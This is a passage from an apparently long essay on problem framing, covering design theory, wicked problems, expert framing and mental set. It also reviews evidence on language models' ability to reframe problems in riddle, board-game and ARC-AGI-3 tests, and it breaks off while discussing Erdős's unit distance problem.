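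Overt deduction of this sort produced 41 per cent of the statements in the puzzle records and 1.3 per cent in the design records. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, which allows 1,122 connections between parts, and attended to about 83 of them, or 7 per cent. One of the students divided the puzzle into its six columns and used 6 of 30 possible connections, or 20 per cent. Any column in the puzzle may affect the next, so the solver can't ignore that link, whereas a designer can often decide which links deserve attention.

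Goel traces these differences to the kinds of limits involved. The rules of a puzzle define it, and a player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. In design, some limits are laws of nature, which nobody can negotiate but which leave many designs possible. Others are social or economic, and people can negotiate them. An architect who persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one is still doing architecture. The designers in the study did try to change the task to suit what they already knew how to do, whereas a student who changed the sum would have been refusing to take part.

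The comparison is small and uneven. The designers were experts and the students were not, the tasks differed greatly in length, and a letter puzzle involves unusually strict logic even for a puzzle. Goel also concedes that the two are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves, which is the level at which Simon and Newell defined problem spaces. The study is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that one kind of mechanism could handle both. It does show that designers, unlike puzzle solvers, can change what they have been asked for, which is useful but also gives someone a reason to check the changes they made.

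Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, attacks Simon's argument. In the example of the house, the problem the architect solves depends on what the architect remembers and how they interpret the request. Each interpretation influences the next, so two architects may solve quite different problems. Dorst concludes that a theory of design must also describe the designer, and that Simon never did this. Simon's statement that an ill-structured problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one merely repeats the assumption that people can solve only well-structured problems. Nor does a vague line between ill-structured and well-structured problems show that they are the same.

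The last point is logically correct, since day and night differ even though no exact moment separates them. But Simon's main claim was about mechanisms, and the same mechanism can produce very different results when given more knowledge. The objection about interpretation is harder to answer. Simon explains how an architect's memory can change a problem but not why it supplies one consideration rather than another, and good and bad frames often differ in which considerations they include.

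Dorst also borrows an example from the management scholar Armand Hatchuel. A group of friends who want to see a good film can search the listings. If they decide to have a party, they have no list of parties to search, so they have to work out what sort of party it could be and how to agree on one. Hatchuel argues that design includes problem solving but can't be reduced to it. A defender of Simon could reply that the friends are recalling earlier parties and adapting them, and neither side has described an experiment that would settle the matter.

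The history of AI hasn't settled the question either. Dorst wrote in 2006 that the attempt to handle open-ended problems with formal representations and procedures had failed. Machines have since learned to handle loosely stated tasks, as Simon expected, but they use neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, which can hardly be called the same mechanism with a larger memory.

The most sympathetic review is by Reed (2015), a former collaborator of Simon's. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* sorts more than forty years of research by four types of problem (puzzles, insight puzzles, classroom problems and design) and four aspects of solving them (representation, search, analogy and stored knowledge). Reed found that the same concepts apply throughout but work differently as problems become less structured. For example, an insight usually solves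 a puzzle but tends to be one step among many in design. Analogies help in both, but designers can rely on them too much. People who saw examples before inventing a toy produced toys resembling the examples, even when told not to.

This is fair support for Simon, but not a demanding test of his view. Concepts as broad as "search" and "representation" would fit almost any finding, and Reed ends by asking whether some social problems are harder than any of those reviewed. The evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that machines are in principle unable to frame problems. We can't tell from an argument about mechanisms whether they do it well.

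### Problems that change during the work

Donald Schön objected to treating the brief as a given. *Co-evolution and emergence in design* (Dorst, 2019) summarises his account of how professionals work: they first *name* the elements of a situation that matter, then *frame* them by choosing a way of seeing the situation that suggests what to do. Then they try something and reflect on whether the move, the frame or the choice of elements was any good.

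Dorst's example is Kings Cross, a nightlife district in Sydney. The phrase "alcohol-related violence" implies a frame in which the city makes the area safer by reducing drinking, which leads to tighter rules and more police. When these no longer improved safety, a design centre proposed treating the district like a music festival. Festival organisers think about transport home, toilets, queues and places to rest, and the centre made recommendations on all of these. Dorst reports that such measures reduced frustration, boredom and violence. This is better evidence that a new frame produces new options than that the frame caused the improvement, because several things changed over ten years and the account comes from someone who used the method.

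Design researchers use the term *co-evolution* for a process in which designers change the problem and the solution together. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, observed it in nine experienced industrial designers, who each had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The process went roughly as follows:

1. The designer explores the problem and notices a pattern. Newspapers make up 40 per cent of the litter, cleaners dislike collecting them, and the railway wants to recycle.
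2. The pattern suggests part of a solution, which is to collect newspapers separately.
3. The designer develops this into a definite proposal, such as a rack beside the bin or at the end of the compartment.
4. The proposal changes the designer's view of the problem, and the designer checks whether earlier ideas still fit.

The cycle continues until problem and solution match. All nine designers had the newspaper idea and presented it as original, and so had all 21 students in an earlier study with the same assignment. People who interpret a brief in their own way may still arrive at the same central idea if they read the same background documents. Several reviewers working from one information pack may therefore provide less variety than their number suggests.

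The designers also changed the assignment. One considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and learned that the train's toilets already worked that way. The designer was shocked and decided to solve that problem too, but asked to consult the railway about this interpretation of the assignment. Another designer noticed the word "system" and expanded the task to include emptying the bins, then narrowed it again by keeping the existing emptying method. This designer later dropped a promising idea about the seats for lack of time. Five judges rated the first designer's solution the most creative and the second designer's the best overall, so narrowing a task isn't necessarily a mistake.

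Other studies suggest that these changes were probably not just an effect of the laboratory. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that such changes occurred regularly in a design team, in both directions, and that the team leader often initiated them. According to *Designing in complexity*, experienced designers often explore a problem by trying out solutions. The theory is less settled than the observations. *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)* finds that researchers have used "co-evolution" for several distinct concepts, and that the term had not been critically reviewed.

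Co-evolution complicates the proposal to check the frame first. A person who approves a brief has approved only its first version, and an AI agent may later be working on a different one. But work on a solution can also expose a fault that nobody could see in the brief, which counts against a strong form of the concealment premise. Both points favour checking the frame again whenever it changes. This is easy when the solver asks, as the designer with the hole in the floor did, but much harder when the solver silently drops part of the task, because the finished design does not show what is missing.

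### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published in the same year as Simon's paper, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that planners' problems, such as where to build a motorway or how to set a tax rate, are inherently different from those of scientists. They called them *wicked problems*, meaning difficult rather than evil. Of the ten characteristics they listed, Reed draws attention to one that goes beyond ordinary design, which is that people can treat every such problem as a symptom of another. Street crime, for example, may be a symptom of moral decay, permissiveness or a lack of opportunity. Stating the problem in one of these ways already takes a side, because blaming a lack of opportunity points towards jobs and schools, while blaming permissiveness points towards the police.

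Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, complains that most of the usual characteristics of wicked problems are simply negations. A wicked problem lacks the definitive solution, the criterion of success and the rule for when to stop collecting information that a tame problem has. The complaint is justified, and it resembles Simon's about "ill structured". But Dunn's own example shows that the concept has some content. People attribute air pollution to the pursuit of profit, to managers seeking promotion in large bureaucracies, or to consumers who want powerful cars and air travel. Each explanation puts the blame on different people and suggests a different remedy.

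Evidence can count against some frames whatever anyone's politics, so the idea that every statement of a problem takes a side can also go too far. If pollution is as bad in economies without private owners, for example, profit can't be the whole explanation. But evidence can't settle whether cleaner air is worth more expensive travel. As Dunn puts it, any recommendation needs value premises as well as factual ones, and a frame can go wrong in either.

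### Two ways a frame can be wrong

Policy analysts call formulating the wrong problem a Type III error, to distinguish it from the false positives and false negatives of statistics. Dunn illustrates it with a story by the systems theorist Russell Ackoff. Tenants complain about slow lifts, and engineers propose more lifts, faster lifts or computer controls, all of which cost too much. A young assistant suggests putting mirrors in the lobbies, which gives people something to look at and makes the wait seem short. Dunn counts the mirrors as the correct formulation and the engineers' proposals as errors.

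That depends on what the people in the building wanted. If boredom caused the complaints, the engineers had misunderstood the situation. But in Dunn's version the delays were also harming employees' work, and a mirror would not shorten them. "The wrong problem" can therefore mean two different errors, which an overseer needs to distinguish. A *descriptive framing error* misdescribes the situation, by leaving out a relevant fact or adding a limit that doesn't exist. A *value-based framing error* misstates what people want, or what they are willing to give up for it.

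Suppose a city asks an AI system to "reduce congestion". The system takes this to mean raising the average speed of cars on the main road during the morning peak, and it recommends an extra lane. But most of the queue is cars waiting to enter a hospital car park, and they would fill the new lane too. The system's framing of the problem leaves out this fact. It also includes a false limit, that the car park entrance can't move, because an old plan lists the wall beside it as protected. That protection has expired. A site visit and a call to the planning office would expose both errors.

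Suppose the system has all this information. Its plan moves the entrance and removes two pedestrian crossings, and it correctly predicts that cars will go faster. The residents had wanted less congestion so that they could get to school and the hospital reliably, and many of them walk. Every factual claim in the plan is true and it meets its target, but the target isn't what the residents wanted. More traffic data wouldn't reveal this, because it would only confirm that cars were moving faster. To find out, somebody has to ask the residents or know them well enough to guess.

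The two kinds of error can look alike. If the system finds that the law allows building on a small park beside the road, it may delete "keep the park" from the brief as a false limit. The limit is not a legal one, but the residents may care about it more than about the traffic. In Goel's terms it is negotiable, so someone has to negotiate it before it is removed.

An AI system may also be able to catch errors about values. What residents want is partly a matter of fact, and the system could survey them or learn from their past complaints. This is harder when they disagree. Losing the crossings may benefit commuters driving through but harm parents, so there may be no single thing "the city" wants that the frame could misstate. If an overseer notices this conflict, somebody still has to decide how to resolve it.

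Dorst describes a child's bicycle seat from the late 1980s, when new safety rules led manufacturers to attach seats to the bicycle frame instead of the luggage rack. The prototype was solid and passed static tests. But in dynamic tests with an 18-kilogram load, it bent the thin rear tubes of some bicycles, because the designers had considered the strength of the seat but not of the tubes that held it up. They lengthened the support so that it met the tubes closer to the axle. An ordinary test of the output had exposed a descriptive error before the product went on sale.

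The failure also made the designers and the manufacturer reconsider what they owed to the children who would use the seat. They had planned its lifetime around one family, but parents resell such seats, which may stay in use for up to twenty years. That was another missing fact, but how much it mattered depended on whether they judged the maker responsible for a child on a third-hand seat long after the warranty had ended. The designers improved the coating and made it easier to see when a parent had attached the seat badly. Testing a new seat against the original brief would not have raised the question of responsibility, and they might never have asked it if the tubes had been a little stronger.

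## How experts frame problems, and when expertise misleads them

Simon's architect framed the house by recalling requirements from memory, so people with more and better-organised knowledge should be better at framing problems in their field. Experiments largely support this. But the same knowledge can also keep experts on a familiar approach when a better one is available, often without their noticing. Both findings matter for oversight because organisations usually ask their most experienced specialist to check a frame.

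### Sorting physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems into groups according to how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. They then sorted the problems again and explained their groups.

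The doctoral students made 8.4 groups on average and the undergraduates 8.6, and students at both levels largely repeated their own sorting the second time. But they grouped the problems very differently. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs together, and seven did the same with two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked unrelated but could both be solved using the conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer over the first sorting, at 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Chi and colleagues consider the possibility that the doctoral students had to work out the underlying principle before they could classify a problem.

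To test this interpretation, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the relevant physical laws varied separately. A novice sorted them by surface features and labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers intended. A fourth-year undergraduate used the laws but still separated problems that involved different objects. The researchers describe only one person at each level, so these results are illustrations more than measurements.

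In another of their examples, a novice's representation can lead to a wrong answer. A block falls from a height onto a spring, and the solver must explain how to find the spring's maximum compression. One physicist saw a "before and after" situation without friction, and equated the block's energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. A novice thought of one formula for gravity and another for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and set them equal.

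With *M* for the block's mass, *g* for gravity, *k* for the spring's stiffness, *X* for the height of the drop above the spring and *y* for the compression, the two approaches give

energy: *Mg*(*X* + *y*) = ½*ky*²

force: *Mg* = *ky*

If a 1-kilogram block falls 75 centimetres onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and *g* is 10 metres per second squared, the energy equation gives a maximum compression of 50 centimetres. The force equation gives 10 centimetres, which is the correct answer to a different question, namely how far the spring is compressed once the block finally comes to rest. A reviewer who checked only the algebra would find nothing wrong, but one who noticed that the force equation leaves out the height of the drop would have good reason to doubt it, even without knowing how to set up the right one.

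Experts seem to get this advantage from the conclusions they draw, not from reading more carefully. In a separate task, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had also circled. The novices had seen the relevant details but did not draw the same conclusions from them. An inexperienced person reading an AI system's brief might likewise notice every important fact and still miss what the facts imply.

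The contrast between experts and novices is probably less sharp than Chi and colleagues' sample of eight undergraduates suggested. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and got different results. Their students varied widely in expertise, so having taken only one course is a poor guide to how someone will represent a problem.

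### A policy problem and a fizzy drink

James Voss and colleagues gave people a problem that, unlike physics problems, had no agreed answer. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes the task. Participants had to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and were responsible for raising crop productivity, which had been low for several years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists with other specialisms, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

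Both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time developing a representation of the problem, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists were experienced scientists, but like the undergraduates, they spent little time on the representation and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have known how to develop a representation but lacked the knowledge to do so for this problem.

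The experiment shows how experts divide their effort, which is weaker evidence for the leverage premise than it may seem. The political scientists presumably thought the analysis was worth the time, but nobody could test their plans on Soviet farms. Long analysis can also be a professional habit.

In a similar study, Jan Maarten Schraagen asked participants to design an experiment to find out what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other fields worked as systematically as specialists in the psychology of the senses, but other specialists rated the non-specialists' designs much worse because they were logical but unlikely to work in practice. This counts against appointing a general expert in framing to check AI work across an organisation. Such a person might follow a sensible procedure and still approve a frame that anyone in the field would know to be impractical.

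### Recognising a situation

Experts often frame a problem without visible deliberation. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fireground commanders, who direct crews at fires, about difficult decisions they had made. The commanders rarely reported comparing options. Usually they recognised the situation as a familiar kind, which brought to mind what to expect and what to do. They then imagined carrying out that action to see whether it would work. If it seemed likely to fail, they adjusted it or considered another.

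In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. Sensing that something was wrong, the lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in the basement, which the lieutenant had not known existed. The lieutenant had rejected a bad frame before having a better one. Overseers need this ability most, and it depended here on knowing how an ordinary kitchen fire behaves.

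Klein's evidence comes from interviews after the event. People remember dramatic successes and make their reasoning sound neater than it was, and officers who trusted a similar feeling and were wrong may be missing from the interviews. The interviews are good evidence that commanders work by recognition, but they don't measure how often that recognition is correct.

### Does finding a good problem lead to good work?

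Experts differ from novices in many ways besides how they frame problems, so the studies above can't show how much of an expert's success comes from framing. Researchers who study *problem finding*, meaning how people discover and formulate problems for themselves, look for a more direct link between framing and success.

In the classic study, reported in *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi showed 31 art students a table holding 27 objects and asked them to choose some, arrange them and draw the result. The students were free to decide what the drawing would be about. The researchers scored problem finding by how many objects each student handled, how closely the student explored them and how unusual the chosen ones were. Students who explored more before drawing tended to produce work that judges rated as more original. Exploration was less strongly linked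 to craftsmanship. About seven years later, the students who had scored higher on problem finding also tended to be more successful artists.

It is striking that an hour or so with a table of objects predicted anything about a career, but the sample was very small for estimating such a relationship. With 31 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about zero and 0.6. The researchers also did not control which students explored the objects. More curious or committed students may have handled more objects, made more original drawings and persisted longer in a hard profession, without the handling causing the other two.

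Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants in total, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Differences in problem finding are therefore associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in creativity scores (0.22 squared). If both scores follow a normal distribution, a person in the top half for problem finding has a 57 per cent chance of being in the top half for creativity, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

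This association is real but far too weak for an organisation to pick its overseers with a problem-finding test. The results also varied widely between studies, depending on the participants' age, the field, and which aspect of divergent thinking (the ability to produce many different ideas) the researchers measured, so no single figure describes all of these cases well.

The correlation compares people with one another, whereas the leverage premise is about different frames for the same task, so the correlation doesn't show that the frame determines only 5 per cent of the value of a piece of work. If everyone in a study chose a reasonable frame, their scores might hardly be related to their results, even though a terrible frame would have ruined the work. Imprecise tests also make correlations look smaller than they are. On the other hand, the correlation could be too high, since people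 who do well on one open-ended creativity test may do well on another simply because the tests are alike. To test the leverage premise directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people good or bad frames and compare the results.

### When a familiar method gets in the way

Abraham Luchins (1942) showed that a few successes with one method can quickly keep people from using a simpler one. *Investigating the effect of Mental Set on Insight Problem Solving* (Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich) describes his experiment, in which participants measured out amounts of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution was to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Several problems in a row had the same solution. Participants then got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 =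 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3. People who had practised the long method hardly ever used the short one, while a control group without the practice almost always did.

Continuing with a method that works adds only a few pours. But Luchins also gave people a similar-looking problem that only the short method could solve, and many of them said it had no solution. A control group solved it quickly. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with a familiar method *mental set*, or the *Einstellung effect*, after the German word Luchins used.

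Luchins's participants acquired their habit within minutes, whereas experts start with habits already formed. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, tested this with a word puzzle and 24 undergraduates, half of whom knew more about baseball than the others. They had to find a fourth word that forms a phrase with each of three given words. For "plate", "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home". For "plate", "broken" and "shot", it is "glass", but a baseball fan will probably think of "home" first, because it fits "plate" and also "broken", though not "shot".

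On neutral puzzles, both groups found 50 per cent of the answers. On the misleading ones, the less knowledgeable group found 40 per cent and the more knowledgeable group only 15. Knowing about baseball brought no benefit even when the baseball answer was correct, with scores of 40 and 38 per cent. The experiment shows that knowledge can hinder problem solving, but not how often it does so at work. The participants were students who had scored at least 15 out of 45 on a baseball quiz, and finding linking words is very different from framing a policy.

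Experts can do worse than novices when a rule change invalidates a frame that used to be right. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, cites a study in which expert accountants who had just read about a tax law disallowing some standard business deductions were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. Expert bridge players also had more trouble than novices adapting to a version of the game with a different bidding procedure.

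### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

The effect can be measured more exactly in chess, because players' ratings place them on a common scale. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe an experiment in which strong players looked for the shortest win from a given position. One solution was a five-move smothered mate, a famous pattern in which a knight traps a king behind its own pieces. A less familiar solution took three moves. Every player soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter.

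The researchers also made a second version by moving one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. They gave this version to weaker players as well, who did not see the first version.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move win when the familiar win was available | Found it when the familiar win was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
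| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

The familiar solution reduced strong players to roughly the level of players three standard deviations below them, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. But the strongest players resisted the familiar solution best, and a Class C player could not find the short one even without the distraction, so the table doesn't show that expertise made anyone worse than a beginner. These players did worse than they could have done without the distraction, whereas Wiley's baseball fans did worse than people who knew less.

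Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded chess players' eye movements to find out why a familiar solution can keep them from finding a better one. After finding the familiar solution, players sincerely reported that they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. Their first idea was directing their attention, so they mostly saw evidence that fitted it.

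An overseer who asks a specialist "did you consider other ways of seeing this?" may therefore get a sincere yes that is only weak evidence that the specialist did. Blocking the familiar solution worked much better, since every strong player then found the other one. The old idea still slowed players who had seen the first version, who took 78 seconds to solve the second, compared with 37 for similar players who had not seen the first. A hospital could try blocking a familiar solution by asking its managers how they would reduce missed appointments if they could not send reminders. The chess result makes this promising, but a badly framed project, unlike the chess problem, may have no better solution to find.

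Chess knowledge can also help with an insight problem. In *When the solution is on the doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) gave chess players and other people the mutilated checkerboard problem, whose solution depends on the colours of the squares. The chess players were more successful and reported less of an "Aha!" experience. According to *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable*, they also felt more certain of their answer. They already thought of colour as part of a board, so they had less to restructure. But the chess players struggled about as much as everyone else on the eight-coin problem, in which people must move two coins so that every coin touches exactly three others, and the solution involves stacking coins.

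The players therefore succeeded on the checkerboard because they had the right knowledge, and their success is not evidence of a general talent for reframing. They could be excellent at judging one frame but only average at judging the next. An outsider would find it hard to tell where their skill ends, because both tasks look like puzzles about moving small objects around.

### When an expert's first impression deserves trust

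Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people can develop reliable intuition if their environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and if they have had a long time to learn these regularities with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often work in such conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel equally sure in both kinds of setting.

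Chess meets both conditions about as well as any human activity. The rules never change, and a player who misjudges a position soon finds out. Yet Candidate Masters missed a three-move win that they were capable of finding. The conditions therefore indicate whether an expert's intuition will be good overall, but they don't guarantee it in an unusual case that resembles a familiar one. A second look at the frame would be most valuable in such cases.

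Most framing decisions don't meet the conditions. Suppose a hospital manager decides that patients miss appointments because they forget. The manager sends reminders, and the rate of missed appointments falls from 10 per cent to 8. This looks like success, so the manager will be readier to blame forgetfulness the next time a similar problem comes up. But perhaps many patients could not get time off work, and evening clinics would have cut the rate to 4 per cent. The manager can't learn this from the results, because nobody opened an evening clinic. The results show how well the solution worked within the chosen frame, but almost nothing about whether another frame would have led to a better one.

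Another obstacle to learning which framings work is the small number of cases. Suppose one way of framing a certain kind of project leads to success 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would need to see nearly 400 projects framed each way. Even if the success rates were 80 and 50 per cent, they would need to see about 40 of each. A chess player can easily play that many games in a month, but a manager may commission only a few dozen large projects in a career, and those projects will differ in many ways besides their framing.

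Some people get this kind of practice. An emergency doctor decides many times a day whether chest pain is a heart problem or something else, and often learns the answer within hours if the patient stays in hospital. But the doctor may never hear about a patient who was sent home with the wrong diagnosis and then admitted somewhere else, so even here the first frame affects which mistakes the doctor learns about. The same doctor may be just as confident about why the department is overcrowded, though that view has been tested far less.

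The advantage premise therefore depends less on an expert's years of experience than on how often they have framed problems like this one and learned how the alternatives turned out. An AI system trained on a field's written record would face a similar difficulty, because that record also lacks the results of untried frames.

One response is to add people who don't share the expert's habits. According to *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, insiders in a field are more prone to inflexibility than outsiders, although both can be a source of creative ideas. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, found a case in which pairing helped on the same kind of word puzzle that had misled the baseball fans. But outsiders make their own errors, as Schraagen's psychologists did, so replacing the specialist with an outsider would remove one source of error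 and add another.

Some outsiders also know things that the specialist had no chance to learn. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe "lead users", who have had to invent their own alternatives because existing products don't meet their extreme needs. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people acquire this knowledge by living with an unsolved problem, and that much of it never gets written down. In the hospital, a patient who received all three reminders but couldn't leave work may be the person best placed to doubt the theory about forgetfulness.

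## Whether AI can reframe a problem it has been given

Language models learn from what people have written, so they could easily pick up the habits that kept strong chess players from seeing a shorter win. They also learn from far more fields than any one person does, which might help them escape those habits. The clearest evidence comes from problems given to the solver with a definite test of success, but which require a better representation. Most language models released before late 2025 did badly on small problems of this kind. In 2026, newer models solved some problems of this kind that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

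### Riddles

*Nazonazo* are Japanese children's riddles that depend on puns, on reading numbers as words, or on taking written characters apart. For *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 201 of them and tested 38 language models released between 2023 and 2025, without web search or worked examples. On a subset of 120 riddles, 126 people averaged 52.9 per cent, models that reason in writing before they answer averaged 17.6 per cent, and the other models averaged 7.6 per cent. Only GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored within the confidence interval for the human average (46.6 to 59.2 per cent).

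Few people scored near that human average, because scores clustered at the bottom and top of the scale. The models may also have scored low for reasons other than poor restructuring, since many of the riddles depend on how Japanese words sound or look, which a model trained on text learns only indirectly.

The most useful result for oversight concerns *verification failure*, in which a model writes the correct answer while reasoning and then gives a different one. Among the four models with usable records, this accounted for between 5 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview) and 39 per cent (Grok 4) of wrong answers. Grok 4 answered 72 of 194 riddles correctly and wrote down the answers to another 48 before dropping them. Keeping them all would have raised its score from 37 to 62 per cent. That is an upper limit, because Mizumoto and colleagues counted every record in which the right word appeared,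 even in passing. Still, a person who reads a system's reasoning may sometimes find a better idea there than in its final answer. The models also made the opposite mistake of settling confidently on a wrong reinterpretation, as people do in a false insight.

### Old habits and reversed rules

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models for the habit that Luchins had found with his water jars. They gave the models six sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which require the full calculation, and six such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the two 7s. If the models had this habit, seeing the long kind first would have made them miss the shortcut more often. But when the models reasoned step by step, they took three steps on the shortcut sums whether or not they had seen the long ones first. Haq and colleagues still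 took this as a sign of mental set, because a person needs only one step, but a general preference for long methods would explain it equally well.

A more basic fault in the study is that three of the twelve answers in its printed key are wrong. For 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, for example, the key gives 15 instead of 16. Under that key, a model that answered every problem correctly would score four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the others. GPT-4o got those same scores when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no mistakes.

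*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) provides better evidence that a familiar meaning can interfere with a model's reasoning. Alam showed 14 models that can read images the final positions of four simple board games and asked who had won or lost. The prompt gave either the usual rule or its reverse, under which, for instance, a player who gets three in a row loses. The boards were the same in both cases, so misreading them could not explain a difference in results. In some versions, Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM. None of the games ended in a draw, so guessing would be right half the time.

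| Wording of the question | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Made-up words | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Made-up words, defined as good and bad outcomes | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with step-by-step reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Made-up words, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.8% | 84.1% |

Under the reversed rule, the models did little better than chance until Alam removed the familiar words. The old meaning of "winner" interfered even though the prompt stated the new rule, so the models did not have to think of it themselves. This recalls the candle problem, where a label on the box changed how people saw it. GPT-5.2 did much better than average but showed a similar gap, scoring 88.0 per cent under the usual rule and 76.4 per cent under the reversed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under the reversed rule.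 All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

Another possible weakness is that models start solving too early. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 reasoning records from 18 models with 1,346 from people thinking aloud. The models most often began building a solution before representing the problem. Successful attempts, by both models and people, first identified the relevant features and limits. When the researchers told the strongest models to follow the order typical of successful attempts, their accuracy on ill-structured problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, though weaker models got worse. The stronger models could apparently represent a problem more carefully than they did by default.

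For questions without a definite answer, one AI model judged accuracy by comparing each response with a reference that another model had written, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that other model's opinion. The models that worked on the text problems were also open-weight systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which are well behind the best models of 2026.

### Games without instructions

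In the interactive test ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, chooses an action and sees what changes. Nobody explains what the actions do, what the rules are or how to win, so the solver has to build almost the whole representation of the problem itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, lists the required skills as exploration, modelling the environment, inferring the goal and planning.

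Frontier models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for the company's models. The model was the same in both cases, so the perfect score was partly due to the software around it, which people had adapted.

Every action counts towards the score, so a solver can't do well by pressing buttons at random until something works. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) built a system in which a model can write a small program that imitates the game, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to try out plans. With it, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,641 actions (about 36 per level), 61 per cent fewer than the human baseline. Moves tried inside the program didn't count towards the score, so the system could still search extensively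 there, but it first had to work out enough of the rules to write the program.

An accurate imitation of the game did not always lead to a high score. In an earlier comparison using Claude Opus 4.8, one version of the system automatically repaired the program whenever it made a wrong prediction. Its programs were much more accurate than those of the other versions, but it scored only 83.07, compared with 88.49 when the model could decide when to ask for a repair. The gap means little, because each version was run only once and newer models later scored at least 98.68 with all of them. The explanation matters more. A program can predict every change on the grid correctly while missing the object of the game, and a person who checked only its predictions would not notice.

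ARC-AGI-3 is an easier case than a city's traffic in one respect, because its designers gave each game a fixed goal and the solver eventually sees whether it has completed a level. A city's residents may want conflicting things, and there is no comparable signal that a traffic plan has satisfied them.

### Points in the plane

The most closely examined reframing by an AI system concerns the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

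Erdős got many such pairs from a square grid. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit turns these into unit distances. Larger numbers with the right prime factors can be sums of two squares in more ways, so larger grids give slightly more pairs per point. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs grows no faster than *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

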